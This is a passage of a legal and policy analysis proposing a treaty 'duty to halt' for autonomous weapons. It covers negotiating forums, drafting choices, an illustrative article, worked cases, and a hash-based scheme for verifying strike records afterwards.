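Russia, China and the United States have joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster convention. Their absence can drive members away. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban in 2025 and 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which was free to use mines against them. A duty to halt would be easier to keep than a ban, since members could still use autonomous weapons. But a member that had given up munitions that lack a recall link might want them back once an enemy began jamming its radios.

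### Amending Additional Protocol I

About 175 states are parties to Additional Protocol I. A new paragraph in Article 57 would apply to all their attacks, so the drafters would not have to define a lethal autonomous weapon system. Any party can propose an amendment under Article 97. Switzerland, which administers the treaty, then consults the other parties and the ICRC and decides whether to convene a conference.

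States have updated the protocol's technical annex on identifying medical units and transports but have never amended the main text. An amendment would bind only the parties that accepted it, leaving some under the old Article 57 and others under the new one. Holding a conference to add one duty would also be a large risk, because it could reopen compromises that took four years to negotiate in the 1970s, and governments that find the present rules too strict might use the conference to loosen them.

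### Development without a treaty

A government can immediately add a duty to halt to its military manual or standing orders. If the manual has the force of an order, the duty binds the operator directly, whereas a treaty does so only if a state implements it. The duty could cover case B as easily as case A. But the government can withdraw it just as quickly, and other states have no right to object.

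Weapons reviews could support the duty to keep the means of stopping a weapon. Article 36 of AP I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If reviewers shared Jensen's reading of Article 57, they would reject a munition that could not cancel an attack. But reviewers can only apply the law as their own government understands it. They generally keep their findings secret, so one state cannot easily learn from another's decision or challenge it.

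Such rules might become customary international law if enough armies adopted them. In 1969 the International Court of Justice required "extensive and virtually uniform" practice, including by the states the rule specially affects, and required that states follow the practice because they believe the law demands it. For autonomous weapons, the specially affected states surely include Russia and the United States.

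A customary duty would also be hard to prove. An aborted dive causes no explosion, and the public seldom hears of it. If the army did publish the incident, it might say it was following policy, which would not show that it believed it had a legal duty. The United States complained in 2006 that the ICRC's study of customary law relied too heavily on military manuals, and it would probably raise the same objection here. The campaign for a treaty also complicates the argument from custom, because governments that call for a new rule risk implying that none exists yet.

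### A weak text with the military powers or a strong one without them

日本時事新聞 argues from Japan's position for keeping the major powers involved. China, North Korea, Russia and the United States did not vote for the October resolution. If they stayed out of a protocol, Japan would take on obligations while its neighbours' weapons remained outside the rules.

A strong treaty could prevent fewer mistaken strikes than a weak text that covers every army, if most of the mistakes are made by armies outside the treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that autonomous munitions make 1,000 mistaken dives a year, and that armies outside the strong treaty launched 900 of them. If the treaty led its members to stop 60% of their own mistaken dives, it would prevent 60 strikes. The weak text would prevent more if it stopped more than 6% of all mistaken dives. But it might stop none if each army could say that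 intervention had not been feasible.

A strong treaty can influence states that stay outside it. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016 as orders fell and political opposition grew. A treaty's influence on outside states would probably be stronger for the duty to keep the means to halt a weapon than for the duty to halt it. If members bought only munitions with an abort command, exporters would have a reason to fit one to every munition they sold. But outsiders can rarely see whether an operator at a ground station used the command.

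A weak text can also undermine stronger existing rules. In 2011, the United States and other major military powers supported a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states blocked it because it would have given legal cover to weapons that the 2008 convention prohibited. Similarly, if a CCW text required armies to stop their weapons only where feasible, they might cite it as the agreed meaning of Article 57, even though the ICRC reads that article to require more.

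On balance, it makes sense to try the CCW first for this duty, as long as the attempt ends in 2028. A duty to halt would mostly require the major powers to use controls that many of their weapons already have, rather than give up weapons as a ban would. The American proposal in September on calling off strikes suggests some agreement is possible. If the expert group cannot recommend a protocol by the 2028 deadline, supporters could take the text to the General Assembly, as governments did with the Arms Trade Treaty. They would lose two years but would have a draft that the major powers had helped write.

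Two neighbours can address Case C without waiting for any of this by agreeing to recall stray munitions and warn each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear accidents in 1971. India and Pakistan have a 2007 agreement to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, which they could extend to missiles and drones with conventional warheads. Bot Mutiny reports that Washington said Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference.

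## How to word a duty to halt

Drafters in any forum that takes up the duty to halt will have to decide who must act, when, and how hard they must try. Every option has drawbacks. The treaty article after the options illustrates one combination of choices, and no government has proposed it.

### Who must act, and when

Governments would most easily accept wording that puts the duty on the state alone and lets each state organise its own forces, but the duty might then never reach the operator. Naming the operator solves that problem but fails in case D, because the commander will probably hear of the ceasefire first. Naming only the commander fails in case A, where the operator sees the airport.

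A wider option covers anyone who can stop the weapon or order others to stop it. That includes a colleague who takes over the screen and a general who has just heard about a ceasefire. But when many people share a duty, each may wait for somebody else to act. Australia's defence policy partly addresses this problem. According to Blycha and colleagues, it requires every AI-enabled function to have an identifiable "Accountable Officer" and the forces to document each handover of that role. A treaty could give the duty to everyone able to act and likewise require one named person to watch the weapon.

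The next choice is how much these people must know before the duty begins. Suppose that 1,000 munitions dive at targets, 10 of which are civilian. The table uses invented figures to show how options that reduce one kind of error increase another.

| The duty begins when | Wrong dives stopped, of 10 | Lawful dives stopped, of 990 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator knows the strike is unlawful | 4 | 0 | Operators gain by not looking |
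| Unlawfulness "becomes apparent" | 5 | 5 | The term has no agreed definition |
| The operator has reason to know | 7 | 20 | Investigators may judge with hindsight |
| The operator has any doubt | 9 | 200 | The army wastes many munitions |

If any doubt obliged the operator to abort, fewer than one in twenty aborted dives would have been heading for a civilian object, so operators would soon learn to ignore their doubts. But a loitering munition can often circle once more, and then a false alarm delays the strike by half a minute and doesn't waste the munition. Two triggers therefore make sense. Doubt should oblige the operator to suspend the strike and check if the weapon can wait. Reason to know should oblige the operator to abort the strike.

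"Reason to know" should be judged by the information the person had at the time. Otherwise the standard would cover people like the Patriot tactical director, whose equipment showed a false track as real.

The duty should also apply from activation until the weapon can no longer strike. Drafters would then not have to decide when an attack begins, and the duty would cover the time between strikes when an army has released several munitions together.

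### Which limits count

The narrowest duty would cover only unlawful targets, using the grounds in Article 57 of AP I. Governments would object to it least, but it would add nothing in case B and little in cases C and D. Copying the list of grounds is also risky, since the ICRC's customary version leaves out special protection. A general reference to IHL avoids this risk.

Adding borders and ceasefires covers cases C and D, but the facts can be hard to judge. The neighbour may have consented to strikes on its territory, or the enemy may already have broken the ceasefire. An operator with only a minute to decide cannot resolve such questions. The wording should require a halt unless the state has expressly authorised strikes across the border or during the ceasefire, and it should leave the government to judge whether that authorisation is legal.

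Only the commander's own limits on area, time and type of target matter in case B. Including them in the treaty would give an army's internal orders some weight in international law, which many governments would resist. One compromise is to require each state to have and enforce a rule for such cases, without making every stray strike on a lawful target a breach of the treaty.

### How hard people must try, and what they must do

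An absolute duty to prevent the strike would give armies a strong reason to buy weapons they can stop. But a state would break that duty whenever a radio failed, and in the 1970s governments rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly. A duty to do everything feasible is more realistic, but it would excuse an army that bought munitions with no abort command.

The two standards can apply at different times. The operator must do whatever is feasible during the dive, while the state has a firmer duty before launch to ensure that the operator can do something. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 working paper by Gubrud and Altmann for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, takes a similar approach. Under their proposal, an operator must refuse to use a system that does not provide positive control over targeting and engagement. A commander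 who lacks enough information to judge the attack must hold fire, and neither can escape responsibility by blaming the system's technical limitations.

Gubrud and Altmann wanted to ban most autonomous weapons and wrote these standards mainly for remotely controlled ones. A treaty that allows autonomous weapons could not adopt the standards in full, but it could bar a state from citing a limitation as an excuse if the state could have avoided it.

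The duty should be to prevent the strike in whatever way endangers people least. "Deactivate" is too narrow, because falling wreckage can also injure people and diverting the munition may be safer. If prevention fails, the state should have to warn those at risk.

### Watching, keeping the means and keeping records

The strictest rule would require operators to watch every munition constantly, which would rule out most uses of swarms. If the treaty required operators to watch but didn't say how closely, one operator could supervise dozens of munitions. Requiring operators to watch closely enough to intervene in time would let the number of munitions per operator depend on the weapon.

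A duty to remain able to stop a weapon needs an exception for the guns that are a ship's last defence, provided the crew can switch them off. An exception for munitions that lose contact is more dangerous. The chair's September draft said that people exercise control "provided they determine" that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a warning from Pakistan's delegate that, under this wording, a good-faith judgement before launch could replace control altogether. An exception for lost contact should therefore also require tight limits that the weapon enforces by itself.

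Record-keeping needs a separate clause from supervision of the weapon, because an army can do either without the other. The EU's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, also separates them. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee those systems effectively (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026).

The drafters must also decide which incidents a state has to investigate. The December 2025 rolling text covered only those that may have violated IHL. That would leave out the stray strike on the hill in case B, even though the same navigation fault might send the next munition across a border. Covering every failed attempt to stop a weapon would reveal more, but it would create more work and tempt operators to hide near misses.

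### An illustrative article

> **Duty to halt an autonomous weapon system (illustration only)**
>
> 1. A strike is *outside authority* if it would:
>    - (a) breach international humanitarian law;
>    - (b) hit the territory of a State that is not a party to the conflict, or breach a ceasefire, unless the Party has expressly and lawfully authorised it; or
>    - (c) fall outside the area, period or types of target the commander has set.
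> 2. A Party shall do everything feasible to prevent a strike outside authority, in the way least dangerous to people, from activation until the weapon can no longer strike. This duty begins as soon as anyone acting for the Party who can halt the weapon, or order others to halt it, has reason to know of the danger from the information available at the time. If that person has doubts and the weapon can wait, the Party shall suspend the strike and check. The Party shall impose the same duties on these individuals in its own law.
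> 3. If only paragraph 1(c) applies, a commander with the necessary authority may instead approve the strike after checking that it is lawful. The Party meets its obligation for such strikes if it orders its forces to follow this rule and enforces the order.
> 4. The Party shall assign a named person to monitor the weapon closely enough to use the available means of halting it in time.
> 5. The Party shall activate the weapon only if a person will be able to halt it until it is physically too late to prevent a strike. This does not apply to:
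>    - (a) a weapon that defends people, ships, vehicles or bases against incoming munitions, if its crew can switch it off at any time; or
>    - (b) a weapon that automatically ends its mission at the limits of an area and period within which the commander has good reason to expect every possible strike to be within authority.
> 6. A Party may not plead that halting was infeasible because it lacked means it could feasibly have kept.
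> 7. If nobody can halt a strike covered by paragraph 1(a) or 1(b), the Party shall immediately warn the State and the people at risk.
> 8. The Party shall keep tamper-resistant records of each activation, strike and attempt to halt. It shall investigate every strike outside authority and every failed attempt to halt one.
> 9. This article does not limit any other obligation under international law or imply a lighter duty for other weapons.

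### The four cases under the article

| Case | Present law | Illustrative article |
|---|---|---|
| A: civilian airport radar; the operator is watching and the link works | Must cancel the attack | Same result |
| A: nobody is watching | A breach if watching was feasible, though lawyers disagree | The state breaches paragraph 4 |
| A: the munition has no abort command | Unclear, and depends partly on which other weapons the army had | The state breaches paragraph 5 at launch, unless 5(b) applies |
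| B: enemy radar outside the box | Depends on the state's own orders | The state must require its forces to halt or get approval |
| C: neighbour's military radar | The state must respect the border, but lawyers disagree about unintended strikes | The state must halt the munition, whatever anyone intended, and warn the neighbour if it cannot |
| D: enemy radar after a ceasefire | Depends on the terms of the ceasefire | The state must halt the munition, or warn the other side if it cannot |

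The article changes nothing for the attentive operator in case A, whom the law already obliges to act. It matters when there is no such operator or the operator cannot stop the weapon. If the army launched a munition with no abort command into a box that contains the airport, it could hardly rely on paragraph 5(b), because a commander with a map would have no good reason to expect every possible strike to be lawful.

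The exception would protect the army if the box contained no civilian radar at launch and someone unexpectedly switched on a portable set half an hour later. Deleting 5(b) would close this gap, but it would also ban any autonomous munition that might fly out of contact.

In case B, the article sets a rule where international law now leaves the choice to each army. An operator who sees the munition leave the box must stop it or call the commander, who can still approve the strike on the lone radar. If the operator does neither, the state has broken the treaty only if it never gave operators this order or does not enforce it.

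In case C, the duty begins when someone who can act has reason to know that the munition will hit the neighbour, so the dispute over intention no longer affects whether the army must act. The article leaves open whether the strike would also be an illegal use of force, and whether the neighbour could respond in self-defence.

Case D shows the value of including everyone who can give orders. If the government has agreed to a ceasefire, it cannot argue that it had no duty because the operator had not heard about it. 5(b) still leaves a gap, because a munition out of contact may keep searching until its hour is up. The state would have to tell the other side where the munition is and when it will expire. Once ceasefire talks are close to success, the commander would also struggle to show good reason to expect every strike in the next hour to be within authority, so the army would have to set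 shorter time limits.

### Whether restating the law could weaken it

Switzerland told the expert group that it would check whether the text preserved existing obligations "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them", according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September. A duty to halt could easily fail this test. An army could cite the words "everything feasible" as proof that Article 57 always required only what was feasible, or argue that the duty is now lighter for other weapons.

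Paragraph 9 is meant to block both arguments, and the reference to IHL as a whole keeps the article from replacing the existing list of grounds. Neither is a complete safeguard, because courts and governments will still interpret the old rule in light of the new one. In September, Türkiye took its own precaution by telling the group, according to a UN transcript, that accepting the wording did not mean accepting it as customary law. Other governments would probably make similar statements when they joined a treaty.

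*Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, argues that disagreement about existing law is itself a reason to write clearer rules. It cites blinding lasers, which governments banned in 1995 after disagreeing about whether existing law already made them unlawful. The precedent is only partly relevant, because a ban leaves an army much less room to argue about what was feasible than a duty to halt does. The argument is still reasonable for the duty to keep the means of stopping a weapon, because governments disagree about that duty so much that there is little settled law for a treaty to weaken.

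### Whether the duty would backfire

A duty that depends on knowledge gives operators a reason to avoid watching, as criminal law already does. "Reason to know" reduces this problem but does not remove it, since an operator with no video has no information to judge by. Paragraph 4 therefore makes the lack of monitoring a breach even if every strike is lawful. An army could still assign a named person far too many munitions to watch. Investigators could expose this by comparing the number of munitions with the time each dive takes.

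Military engineers may object more strongly to the stop channel, because an enemy could exploit any receiver. An enemy could do the most harm by redirecting the munition rather than stopping it, so designers can limit the danger by building a receiver that accepts only a stop command. The article does not require remote steering, and the munition can steer itself to an empty field.

Watching is harder to secure, because the munition has to transmit and the enemy can trace its signals. It could search without transmitting and send a signal only when it has picked a target, which would also alert the operator at the right moment. But the signal would warn the enemy just before the dive, and some radars would switch off in time.

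The most serious practical objection to a strict duty to keep control is that an enemy could ground an army's munitions by switching on a jammer. Israel told the expert group that commanders can exercise human judgement through design, planning and activation, without supervising the weapon at every stage. Armies that expect heavy jamming would probably prefer that approach.

Paragraph 5(b) partly addresses them. An army could still send munitions into a jammed area if it drew the box away from airports and borders and kept the time short. Blycha and colleagues propose something similar for defence, in which a system that is out of contact loses its authority when it reaches the limits of its mission plan. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

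The exception would not satisfy an army that wants to hunt radars near a city full of civilian transmitters. The article would oblige the army to use a weapon that someone can stop, such as a drone controlled through an optical fibre, or to leave some radars alone. That is a real military disadvantage, and governments would probably fight harder over paragraph 5 than over any other part of the text.

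The last objection is that disobeying a commander's order is a matter for the army, not for other states. This is a good argument against treating every stray strike as an international wrong, and paragraph 3 reflects it. But other states have an interest in whether an army controls its weapons, since a fault that sends one munition 1 km outside its box can send the next one over their border. The compromise also gives commanders an incentive to set a huge box, because they will then seldom have to report a strike outside it. Paragraph 5(b) offsets this incentive only for munitions that may lose contact, so a treaty would also need separate limits on area and duration, like those in the UN drafts.

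### Checking compliance after a strike

Arms inspectors usually measure physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors could tell them apart by the radiation from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this example and observes that AI has no comparable test. Research into the inner workings of AI models does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

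Software is also easy to replace after an inspection, so in 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each use of force afterwards. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, updated the scheme, which works roughly as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A device computes a *hash* of the recording, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the data. It stores the code with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because its design is public.
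3. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fired and a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the station's code, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. An international body collects the codes. The army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the data no longer have military value, the body asks for a recording and computes its hash again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the recording since the attack.

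Nobody can reconstruct the video from the code, so a leak from the international body would reveal no military secrets. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks.

The scheme would need changes to support a duty to halt. It was designed to prove that a person ordered each strike, but nobody orders the individual strikes of an autonomous weapon. The records would instead have to show when the munition selected its target, what the operator could see, and whether a stop command was sent and received.

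Suppose in case A the munition begins its dive at 14:20:00 and hits the airport's radar a minute later. If the station's log contains no stop command, investigators would ask why the operator did not act. If the log shows a command at 14:20:25 but the munition's last message came at 14:20:10, the link probably failed. If the munition acknowledged the command and continued its dive, the fault is in its design or software.

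A munition that destroys itself when it strikes also destroys its glass box, so Altmann suggests that it send its data to the station just before the attack. Jamming would prevent this in many of the cases where investigators most need the data. Altmann lists self-destructing weapons among the problems that still need work, along with automatic close-in defences and ways of cheating.

The international body could choose recordings at random or ask for one after a suspicious incident. Suppose an army has registered 1,000 strikes and 20 of the recordings would reveal a breach. If inspectors pick 100 at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one breach. If only one recording would reveal a breach, the chance is 10%. Random checks can therefore detect a habit of leaving screens unattended, but to check a single strike on an airport, inspectors should request the recording of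 that strike.

Records of successful halts would also give other governments evidence that an army does stop its weapons.

### What the records cannot prove

A matching code shows that nobody changed the recording after the glass box sealed it, but an army could still have fed the device staged video. The code also doesn't cover munitions that the army never registered. Altmann suggests looking for outside signs of cheating, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Under a ban, those signs would expose a secret autonomous weapon. They are less useful under a duty to halt, which allows autonomous weapons, so investigators would have to rely more on wreckage, witnesses and satellite images.

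The records also reveal little about what the operator understood. A video can show that the airport was on the screen, but not that the operator recognised it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult even to prove which person gave a command. They suggest physical keys for which the operator and commander are personally accountable, but people can lend or steal keys. Above all, if nobody tried to stop the munition during an attack, the record does not show whether the stop command would have worked. Armies would have to test the command regularly and record those tests.

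Such records can be detailed. A recent civilian security standard for AI, quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, requires logs to include who approved an action, when, with what settings and with what result. Blycha and colleagues propose recording which version of the orders was in force and a digest of the data behind each decision. In case D, those records would help show whether news of the ceasefire had reached the munition.

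The UN drafts came closest to this in their language on traceability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that some participants found the language missing in early 2026 and wanted it back. It had returned by the July draft, and the ICRC urged governments to keep it. But even if an army can trace a weapon's decisions internally, outsiders may still be unable to check the weapon.

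An army could also stop cooperating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips could verify how drones make decisions. It warns that a state could halt verification and break its commitments at any moment, though the arrangement might last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind if the other broke it.

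AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, finds that the most durable verification arrangements arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Most governments do not yet see that much at stake in whether another army can abort its weapons. Two nuclear-armed neighbours might, because each could mistake the other's stray munition for the start of a war. They would not have to wait for a treaty, because a trusted intermediary could, as Altmann suggests, hold the codes and confirm that a recording is genuine.
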